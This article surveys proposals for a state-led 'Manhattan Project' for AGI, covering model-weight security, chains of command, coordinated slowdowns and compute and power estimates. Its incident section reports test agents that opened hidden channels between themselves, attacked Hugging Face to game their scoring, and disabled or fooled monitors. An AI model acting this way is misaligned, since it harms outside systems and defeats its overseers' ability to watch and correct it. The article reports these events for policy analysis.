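# National Mobilisation and Large-Scale Investment for Developing AGI Safely

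## What would it mean to mobilise a nation for AGI?

National mobilisation for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the proposal that a government should put its money, infrastructure, security services and legal authority behind the development of AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Its supporters envisage an effort on the scale of a wartime or space programme, and most often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. Some think that private companies cannot develop such systems safely, while others mainly want their own country to build them before a rival does. The best-known versions of the proposal are American, with China as the rival.

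### The basic terms

AGI has no agreed threshold, and advocates of a state programme define it differently. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond cited forecasts of "weak" AGI, meaning a single system that can compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) sets a much higher bar. It comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security consequences of trade with China. The report defines AGI as at least human-level in all cognitive domains and adds that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This second kind of system is close to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many writers expect the step from the first kind of system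 to the second to be short, because a system that can do all intellectual work can also do AI research and so help to build its successor.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They measure it in FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres. These chips use a great deal of electricity, so plans for AGI often include power stations and building permits, as plans for heavy industry do.

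Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, so a thief who takes the weights of the world's best model wipes out most of its developer's lead over its closest competitor. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If alignment fails badly enough in a capable enough system, the result is loss of control, in which the system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer correct it, confine it or switch it off. Milder failures already happen. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new cases that month in which their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke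 into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. The fear is that a system nobody can stop could do something similar.

### Four things a government can mobilise

A call for mobilisation can be a call for any of four things:

- public money, in the form of grants, contracts, loans or share purchases;
- public infrastructure, meaning electricity, sites for data centres, and chips;
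- state security, which protects weights, staff and buildings against spies and saboteurs;
- state command, under which officials decide which models to train, when to stop, and who may use the result.

All four appear together in the AGI paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memos to the President*. The Project, a US think tank concerned with technological competition with China, wants new funding vehicles for a series of Manhattan-style programmes. It also wants a national infrastructure bank that would offer cheap loans, guarantee other lenders' loans and buy shares. Its other proposals are an AGI computing cluster on a military installation, run by a general officer, and rules to protect model weights.

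Most proposals are narrower, and the parts of a mobilisation can easily be pursued separately. The USCC's 2024 recommendation is mostly about money. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The recommendation would also give the government some command over suppliers, though not over AI developers. The Commission wanted the defence secretary to give goods that the AI industry needs a "DX rating", the highest priority grade in US defence procurement. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before other customers' orders. A company building a data centre could therefore get equipment sooner and still decide what to train there.

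A government can also influence how companies train AI models without funding the training. In the Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond sorted AI research into three tiers of risk. The middle tier covered models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The state would not fund their training, but companies would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep their model weights secret. A government could also impose security requirements alone. The Special Competitive Studies Project would make cybersecurity standards compulsory for AGI developers, which a government could do even if the industry were wholly private.

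Mobilisation can also mean several projects rather than one. The think tank argues that AGI depends on more than hardware, so the country can afford several "moonshots" at once and improve its odds by trying different approaches. Other advocates want to bring the compute, staff and models of several developers into one place. This consolidation raises much harder questions about power than a set of parallel contracts does.

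### From research grants to nationalisation

The proposals also differ in how much authority the state takes over frontier developers, the companies or bodies that train the most capable models of their time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives examples of greater state authority in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

| Form of involvement | What the state does | Who decides what to train | Example |
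|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Pays for studies and prototypes | The researchers, within the terms of the grant | A $2 billion AI research campaign by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which the Special Competitive Studies Project calls the high mark of US ambition |
| Purchasing | Buys models, services or computing capacity | The company, with an eye to its customer | The multiyear contracts in the USCC recommendation |
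| Regulation | Sets conditions that bind every developer | The company, within the rules | The middle risk tier in the Foundation for American Innovation essay |
| Public-private partnership | Shares facilities, costs and oversight with companies | Both, by agreement | The joint venture of cloud companies, AI developers and government in Situational Awareness |
| Forced consolidation | Makes developers pool their work | Officials, through the joint body | The compulsory joint venture for high-risk research in the Foundation for American Innovation essay |
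| Nationalisation | Takes ownership of the companies | Officials | A possibility in Situational Awareness, though not the expected form |

The rows are ordered by the government's authority, not by cost. A government could spend far more as a customer than it would by taking over one company. The categories also overlap. A customer who provides most of a company's revenue can dictate terms that no regulator would get through a legislature. Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading developers will "voluntarily" agree to merge, and the quotation marks are his. That merger would formally be a partnership, but if the developers can't realistically refuse, it belongs one row further down.

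A state can also own the most important machines in an AGI project without nationalising the companies that use them. Under Hammond's plan, companies would go on doing the work, but the riskiest training runs could take place only in secure data centres that the government owns. American defence policy has a standard arrangement of this sort, the government-owned, contractor-operated plant, and the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) contains a proposal for a new one to make drones. A state can also control a company closely without owning a share of it. People who object to "nationalisation" are often objecting to control, which several of the milder-sounding forms also bring.

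In the autumn of 2026, the United States was near the light end of the table. Lau and colleagues report that the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with President Donald Trump on 29 September, and they count it among the month's voluntary measures. That same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, which would have moved the country about a row down the table.

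### Where the idea came from

Hammond made the first of the three best-known calls in *Politico* in May 2023, and expanded on it a week later for the Foundation for American Innovation. He wanted a Manhattan Project for AI safety, in which the government would bring the leading companies together, make them collaborate on alignment research, and prevent an arms race between them. He chose the analogy to distinguish himself from people who wanted a pause. He also wanted public money to train models well beyond what companies could then justify commercially, so that researchers could study the dangers early. An opponent could fairly call that a capabilities programme with a safety purpose.

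In a 2024 chapter, Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028, whether or not people in San Francisco liked it. He reasoned that officials would not leave such a militarily important technology to start-ups.

On 19 November 2024, the USCC sent Congress its annual report, which all twelve commissioners had voted for. Of its 32 recommendations, the Commission singled out ten as most important. The first was that Congress create and fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The recommendation's stated aim is "U.S. AGI leadership". It gives no budget, names no agency to run the programme, and contains nothing about safety, such as alignment research, tests before release or protection of weights. Commissioner Michael Kuiken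 told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. He said the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

In eighteen months, the label "Manhattan Project" had gone from describing a plan for safety research to describing a plan for winning a race. These aims can conflict directly. Hammond hoped that a joint project would "forestall the present arms-race dynamic", whereas the Commission told Congress to enter the race and win it. Readers therefore have to find out which aim someone has in mind when they call for a "Manhattan Project for AI".

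The Commission no longer seems to be pushing for an AGI programme. Its 2025 report has 28 recommendations, ten of them marked as key, and none of the nine published key ones calls for such a programme. The tenth, on US-China competition in advanced technology, is classified, so it may repeat the call. That year's grand national goal was "Quantum First", leadership in quantum computing by 2030. The report dealt with AI mainly through export controls, proposing that Chinese customers rent access to advanced American chips through the cloud instead of buying them. New membership probably doesn't explain the change, since eight of the twelve commissioners, including Kuiken, had also signed the 2024 report.

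The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November 2026, by which time Kuiken was vice chair, has a chapter on China's effort to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to weights. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, the Commission recommends independent safety assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses. It also wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that their sales to China do not take up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The summary does not mention a renewed call for an AGI Manhattan Project. It does not cover all 30 recommendations, but it would probably have included that one. This suggests that the Commission made its most famous proposal only once and then returned to its usual work on export controls and supply chains.

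The slogan has lasted better than the recommendation. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press, and cites Wright's remark as one of many examples.

### Three claims that people run together

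Behind the slogan are three separate claims about a state project to develop AGI:

1. It is likely to happen.
2. It is necessary if AGI is to be safe.
3. It would be a good thing, all told.

None of these claims implies the others. Someone can think a state project is nearly certain and dread it, or think it is necessary for safety and still oppose it because they believe a government in sole control of AGI would be a worse danger than an accident. A project could also be worth having for reasons unrelated to safety, which was roughly the Commission's position in 2024.

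They also need different kinds of evidence. The first is a political forecast that events will settle. The period Aschenbrenner forecast has only just begun, and a voluntary accord falls far short of a merger of the leading developers in a secure location. The second is a comparison, and is true only if private companies under good public rules, an international body, or an agreed halt could not reach the same level of safety. The third covers all other considerations, including the money, the effect on rival countries, and who would check the people in charge.

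Aschenbrenner's chapter shows how easily the three claims blur together. He calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", and one of his headings reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". But in another section he argues that the project is the only way, and he ends up calling it the only sane option. A reader can come away persuaded of all three claims, even though he presented his argument as being about the first.

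The second claim is also ambiguous, because "necessary" may apply to some parts of mobilisation and not to others. Aschenbrenner writes that security alone is, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary, since no private company could stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing its model weights. If he is right about this threat, it follows directly that the state must help guard the weights, with vetting, surveillance and armed protection for data centres. Putting officials in charge of training runs would need a separate argument.

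## Why might companies be unable to develop AGI safely alone?

The best-known case against leaving AGI to private companies is Aschenbrenner's, in Situational Awareness. He describes himself as a believer in the American private sector who changed his mind about AGI after joining an AI company. His reasons are scattered through the chapter. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. AGI will lead within a few years to superintelligence, which will be the most powerful military technology of its time.
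2. Hostile states will therefore do all they can to steal the weights, and no private company can stop them without the state.
3. A technology this powerful needs a legitimate chain of command, and only the government has one.
4. Developers may have to give up part of their lead (the time by which they are ahead of the next developer) to solve safety problems. Competing companies won't do this unless something makes them act together.
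5. In an intelligence explosion, when AI systems speed up AI research and so their own improvement, somebody will have to make life-and-death decisions quickly on ambiguous evidence. Companies lack the seriousness for this, and regulators lack the speed.
6. So the government has to take charge of developing superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner presents the argument as a forecast, which can be right even if its premises are false, as long as officials believe them. The argument shows that safety requires a state project only if the premises are true and lead to government control rather than something weaker. He expects this control to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

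### Guarding the weights

The theft argument has the most detailed research behind it. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier developers. They listed 38 ways attackers could get at model weights, such as bribery, stolen passwords and armed break-ins. They also defined five security levels, each based on the kinds of attackers it should stop.

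| Level | Attackers it should mostly stop | Example of a measure | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication | No number set |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff computers | No number set |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard | Two |
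| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network | Eight |

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community, which is close to Aschenbrenner's premise. However, the experts it consulted disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If they are right, a government project would lose its weights too. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, along with Google and Microsoft, among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

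In a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Nevo described what a government could contribute. The National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would test developers' security every quarter by attacking their systems with methods that commercial testers cannot replicate. Intelligence agencies would collect warnings of theft and sabotage, and would speed up security clearances so that company staff could read those warnings. Staff vetting would become stricter, which might require exceptions to employment law. The largest contribution would be a set of SL5 data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, which the state would own and run in partnership with companies, much as the US Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Nevo thinks nobody is likely to build an SL5 data centre without government support.

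Nevo also explains why the market doesn't provide this security. A company bears only a fraction of the harm that a theft would cause, and if it spends heavily on security while its competitors don't, it falls behind. At the time, Google DeepMind planned to use SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, but SL2 would not stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee.

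Outsiders can't easily tell how much has improved since, because developers do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that model weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. It also warns that a national project would not be easy to secure.

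Defensive designs, at least, have progressed. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, developers could now use proven technology to build secure sites for running finished models, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A defence ministry might accept those limits, but they would be much harder to work under during training, when researchers change the code constantly.

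The techniques and know-how behind the models are also worth stealing, as well as the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the framework to cover them and identified 44 ways of stealing them. An employee can give away some of these insights in a short conversation, which a locked data centre does little to prevent. Vetting and counterintelligence, which governments are used to doing, might do more. All this supports the claim that companies can't keep out the most capable states by themselves. But nothing on Nevo's list requires officials to decide what a company trains, and Nevo expects that companies could adopt the tools themselves, either voluntarily or under a legal requirement.

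### One target or several

A government willing to guard AGI would still have to choose between guarding several companies and merging them first. Rose Hadshar and co-authors consider this choice in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024). They grant that a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more resources to protect them with. But they argue that the US government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it, and that the companies would have good reason to comply because they have so much money at stake. They add that a single project might provoke heavier and earlier attacks from China, before its defences were ready.

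Merging projects leaves fewer separate security systems that can fail, but the number of people and buildings to protect depends on the total size of the effort. If three companies merge and keep all their staff, a foreign intelligence service has as many people to bribe as before. If the merged project then grows well beyond the three companies combined, it could end up more exposed to espionage than they were.

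Suppose, for illustration, that three companies have equally good models and each independently runs a 20 per cent risk of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one loses its weights is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. A merged project would be safer if its own risk stayed below that, even under heavier attack. But if government help cut each company's risk to 5 per cent, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, and the merged project's risk would have to be below 14 per cent. The advantage of merging shrinks further if the companies' risks are linked, for instance because all three use the same flawed software, since the combined risk is then closer to that of a single company.

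Nobody knows the real numbers. Hadshar and co-authors call their paper a rough research note, say they are not experts on whether the state could secure several projects, and leave open whether a merger would make theft less likely overall. They think a merger would help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

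### A legitimate chain of command

Aschenbrenner's next argument would hold even if companies had perfect security. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, even without staff cooperation, because AI would by then be doing most of the staff's work. He trusts courts, constitutional checks and generals who refuse illegal orders because these safeguards have lasted for centuries, but he writes that AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested".

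His comparison with nuclear weapons supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. He notes that private companies help make components for American nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a complete one. The government commands the weapons without running every laboratory that contributes to them. It could likewise leave the training of superintelligence to companies while reserving military use for itself or claiming a veto over the release of models. The government has begun to do something like this. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this jolted the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.

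A good answer on Aschenbrenner's side is that a superintelligent model is usable as soon as training ends, while it is still on the company's servers, whereas a bomb component is harmless until somebody assembles the bomb. A government veto over release would come too late if the company or the model were the danger. The government would need some authority inside the company before training ends, such as inspectors or the right to approve large training runs.

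People also disagree about whose command is legitimate. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner could see this as a private company overruling the military of an elected government. The employees who signed the letter wanted their own companies to refuse the same uses, which no company could do if the state ran the project.

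### Giving up part of a lead

A company's lead over its competitors limits how long it can delay for safety. Suppose a company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer. Acting alone, it can spend one month on extra safety work before it loses first place. If the American companies slow down together, they can spend up to eight months before the Chinese developer catches up. Aschenbrenner thinks competing companies will not coordinate this by themselves, and that some would abandon safety to win.

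Many people inside the companies now say much the same. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement in which employees asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it ever became necessary. According to Axios, the signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any single lab from slowing down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. In February, Anthropic had rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control it (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

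In August, OpenAI slowed down alone. It delayed its Astra model and paused part of the training of its latest models, and at the end of the month its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. This shows that companies can give up some of their lead, but OpenAI slowed down after a serious accident, and the argument is about slowing down before one. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause and said that what matters is whether labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, adds that nothing guarantees that they will.

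If the argument is right, developers need something that binds all of them at once, such as a merger, a law or an enforceable agreement. The employees asked for an international framework, not a merger. A national project would still have a foreign rival, so its leaders might not feel free to use the months it had gained.

### Deciding quickly on unclear evidence

Aschenbrenner imagines someone having to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months when alignment tests look ambiguous, the next model might go wrong, and intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights. No developer has faced quite that choice, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI misjudged some ambiguous warning signs about its own models.

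The company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran large numbers of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Many had been stuck on tasks that turned out to be impossible. Their recorded reasoning suggests that most joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could cheat. Some wrote that the attack was probably outside their task and carried on anyway, while others declined to take part.

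OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the agents' message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, after the agents had crashed an internal service, the security team repaired it and the tests resumed. Those in charge of the repair did not know what the other team had seen in May. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI took another four days to connect it to its own agents.

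This is evidence for Aschenbrenner's doubts about companies. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have said that their models hacked real systems during tests. Before the break-in, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found that companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality, and that agents could disable or fool it.

### Would a state project have prevented the break-in?

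Most of the causes OpenAI gives have little to do with who owns the laboratory. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not applied them to these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with the incident in mind. It had also left off many of the safeguards that its customers' models have, because the tests were meant to find out what the models could do. A government laboratory would have the same reason to leave them off. During training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles by forbidden means, and officials have no obviously better way to train them.

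A state project would probably have isolated the agents better. They reached Hugging Face through an internal service with its own internet connection, which they could hardly have done in a facility built to SL5 standards. But a regulator could require the same isolation from a company, and OpenAI has since restricted internet access and tightened its test environments without a change of ownership.

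Whether a state project would have acted on the early warnings depends on its design. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists what such a project would need, without taking a position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development. The list includes mandatory reports of dangerous capabilities, a protected channel for dissent, emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders can trigger, and a board with the legal power to refuse a new training run. The paper cites CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence, as a precedent. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

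OpenAI's new rule is at least as fast on paper. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A state project without such rules could have missed the May warning in the same way, especially if secrecy kept its teams from talking to each other.

A secret project might also have hidden the accident. Hugging Face, an outside company, disclosed the break-in first. OpenAI then let three independent investigators work on its premises for six days and publish what they found. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the investigators' remit, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three. Even so, the public and other developers learned a good deal that a classified project could easily have justified withholding. A state project would probably have made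 the break-in less likely through stricter isolation, but stricter isolation and a clear duty to stop would have achieved most of the same reduction in risk at a private company.

### From state involvement to state control

In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a government takeover need not follow even if all of Aschenbrenner's premises are true. Aschenbrenner relies heavily on the example of the Manhattan Project, but most military technologies did not develop that way. Electricity, for instance, transformed war without a secret government crash programme to invent it. The B-29 bomber, one of Aschenbrenner's own examples, also supports Tabarrok's argument, since it cost more than the atomic bomb and was built by Boeing, a private company, in partnership with the military.

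A reader's reply beneath the post makes the best case for treating AGI differently. A government can keep a technology from a rival only if developing it involves a step the rival can't easily repeat. Electricity had no such step, but AGI may have one in the chips and huge computing clusters needed for training. A rival who steals the weights skips that step, so the government has a reason for secrecy that it never had with electricity. This is a good reason for close government involvement, but it repeats the theft argument. If Aschenbrenner's project ended up looking like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing, he and Tabarrok would disagree about little.

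The theft argument supports state help and security rules that companies can't opt out of. The chain-of-command argument supports state command over military use, and perhaps giving officials a say before the largest training runs. The argument about leads supports an authority that can make every developer slow down at once, but a regulator could exercise that form of command without directing anyone's research. Only the argument about fast decisions supports putting officials in charge of the development itself, and that is where there is the least evidence that they would do better than companies. Aschenbrenner himself writes that he is not confident a government project would be competent at it.

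## How much computing power could a national project add?

Besides security and authority, a government could give an AGI project money, most of which would go on compute. The most detailed public estimate of how much compute it could buy comes from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Berg and Ho imagined a project, started by the US government, that pools the private sector's chips and takes about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They calculated that it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That would be nearly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and about 500 times that of the largest run when they wrote, xAI's Grok 3, which they put at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They assumed money and political support in order to examine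 the physical limits, and did not recommend or predict such a project.

### From a budget to a training run

Berg and Ho did the calculation in two ways, one of which starts from a budget. In its most expensive year the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), which would have been about $122 billion in 2025. NASA's share at the peak of Apollo was 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion. From the larger sum, the steps are:

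1. A fifth of the money goes on things other than hardware, which leaves about $195 billion a year.
2. Each dollar of hardware provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. This is the figure for Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, when it works with 16-bit numbers.
3. Hardware becomes 30 per cent better value each year, so three equal annual budgets buy as much as 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 budgets at the first year's prices. The total is about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
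4. Chips run twice as fast with coarser 8-bit numbers, but in training they reach only about 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. Multiplying by 2 and by 0.4 leaves about 1.4 × 10²².
5. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The estimate is proportional to the budget, so spending at the Manhattan Project's rate would give about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Berg and Ho assume three consecutive years of spending at the peak annual rate, so the Apollo-sized project would cost about $730 billion in total.

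Berg and Ho's other calculation starts from chip sales. Using Nvidia's revenue and the American share of the world's AI compute, they valued the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion and expected buyers to add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 this would come to 27 million H100 equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as several H100s. They write that running all of them for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but they don't show the working, and the figure looks a little high. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so under the speed assumptions from the budget calculation, 27 million of them would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, which is still close to the headline figure.

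The calculation based on sales includes no extra chips. Berg and Ho extrapolated how many chips American companies would have bought anyway, then assumed that one project could use them all. They estimate in a footnote that consolidation alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and bring scaling forward by about a year. They put the total acceleration at about two years. Most of the second year would have to come from using nearly every chip for a single training run, whereas companies keep many of their chips for experiments and for serving customers.

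They also concede that nobody can scale up a thousandfold in one step. Developers need intermediate trial runs, which have to happen one after another. This may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and much more human effort to train than expected.

### Is there enough electricity?

Berg and Ho thought it would be a while before power supply held the project back. They estimated that it would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), compared with the 5.7 GW that New York City uses on average. The United States was due to install 8.8 GW of newly planned gas-fired capacity in 2027, which would have been enough to meet that need.

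Berg and Ho's figure of 7.4 GW is probably mistaken, because they multiplied the chips' power draw by the same 40 per cent utilisation that they used for speed. A chip at 40 per cent utilisation may draw close to full power throughout, since it spends the rest of the time waiting for data or doing work that doesn't count towards the total. Without the utilisation factor, the estimate rises to 7.4 ÷ 0.4 = 18.5 GW.

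Epoch AI's later figures also suggest that 7.4 GW is too low. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports Epoch's estimate that this hardware needs over 10 GW. At that rate, 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 18 GW. The real need could be somewhat lower, because Epoch bases its power figures on each chip's maximum rated draw, but it is unlikely to be close to 7.4 GW.

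The new gas plants, at 18.5 GW, would cover less than half of the demand. Berg and Ho's fallback was to take power from existing plants near two large sites, at Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania. They calculated that this would use about 2 per cent of generating capacity in Texas, or 6 per cent in Pennsylvania, and concluded that local people would barely notice. With the higher figure, it would use about 10 per cent in Texas or 29 per cent in Pennsylvania, which is enough for local people to notice.

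The correction would delay the project by months, but not make it infeasible. With 8.8 GW, it could run nearly half the chips and reach about 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, or the full 2 × 10²⁹ in about 210 days. If compute for the largest runs grew fourfold a year until 2030, a possibility considered in an earlier Epoch report, a factor of two would equal six months of growth. A project could also spread a run over several sites, an option Berg and Ho left out to test the hardest case for power.

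### Companies already spend more than Apollo did

Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 is close to $244 billion, an annual sum that in 2025 looked like one only a state would commit. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the companies' plans for the year: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The four plans total up to $740 billion, or $828 billion with SpaceX, which owns xAI. The larger sum is not far short of the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defence.

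Berg and Ho's figures imply a US GDP of about $30.5 trillion. The four companies' plans equal about 2.4 per cent of that, and slightly less of 2026 GDP, which is larger. But the comparison with Apollo makes the companies' effort look larger than it is, because they spend this money all over the world and some of it goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses a narrower measure, by which investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking was 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share.

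| Spending | Dollars a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project in its peak year | $122 billion at 2025 scale | 0.4% |
| NASA in Apollo's peak year | $244 billion at 2025 scale | 0.8% |
| Investment in US computing infrastructure, early 2026 | About $430 billion | 1.4% |
| Plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026, worldwide | Up to $740 billion | About 2.4% |

Even on the narrower measure, private investment is well above Apollo's peak. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the world's stock of 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026 has grown at that rate, it will reach nearly 40 million around the start of 2027. Berg and Ho expected 27 million in the United States at the end of 2027, so private buyers may reach that number about a year early.

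An Apollo-sized public budget on top of this would add a third to the four companies' spending. If compute rose in proportion, and the trend were still fourfold growth a year, the extra money would put compute two or three months ahead of the trend. Even that assumes the government could buy chips that the companies would not have bought, without driving up the price.

### What public capital could still add

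Pooling developers' chips would add far more computing power than the money would, because each developer has only a fraction of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If they used half, a merger would give the joint project between three and five times what OpenAI had, which is consistent with Berg and Ho's factor of four to five. Pooling more than that would mean taking chips from cloud customers outside frontier AI.

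Many of the developers' own chips are already answering customers' requests, and the customers' payments help to finance new data centres. A project that moved all those chips to training would cut off a large part of the industry's income, which the state would have to replace. The project could avoid that expense by leaving existing services running, but it would then have fewer chips for training and gain less than fourfold.

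Epoch found that power plants above 3 GW have historically taken about five years to build, while the largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two. Companies can shorten some of the wait for turbines by spending more, but a government can also issue permits and legally require suppliers to fill a project's orders first. Berg and Ho put the cost of their gas plants at about $8 billion, a few per cent of one year's Apollo-sized budget. A government that only sped up power and permits might therefore add more compute per dollar than one that bought chips.

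Government chip orders would add little computing power in the short run, because supply is more or less fixed and buying ahead of others mostly changes who gets the chips. Guaranteed orders over many years could persuade manufacturers to build more factories, but these would come too late for a training run in 2027. Berg and Ho note that a war over Taiwan might prompt a government to start a national project but would also make Nvidia less likely to deliver the chips.

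The companies' finances look weaker than their budgets suggest. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the third quarter of 2026, all of the five big spenders except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending.

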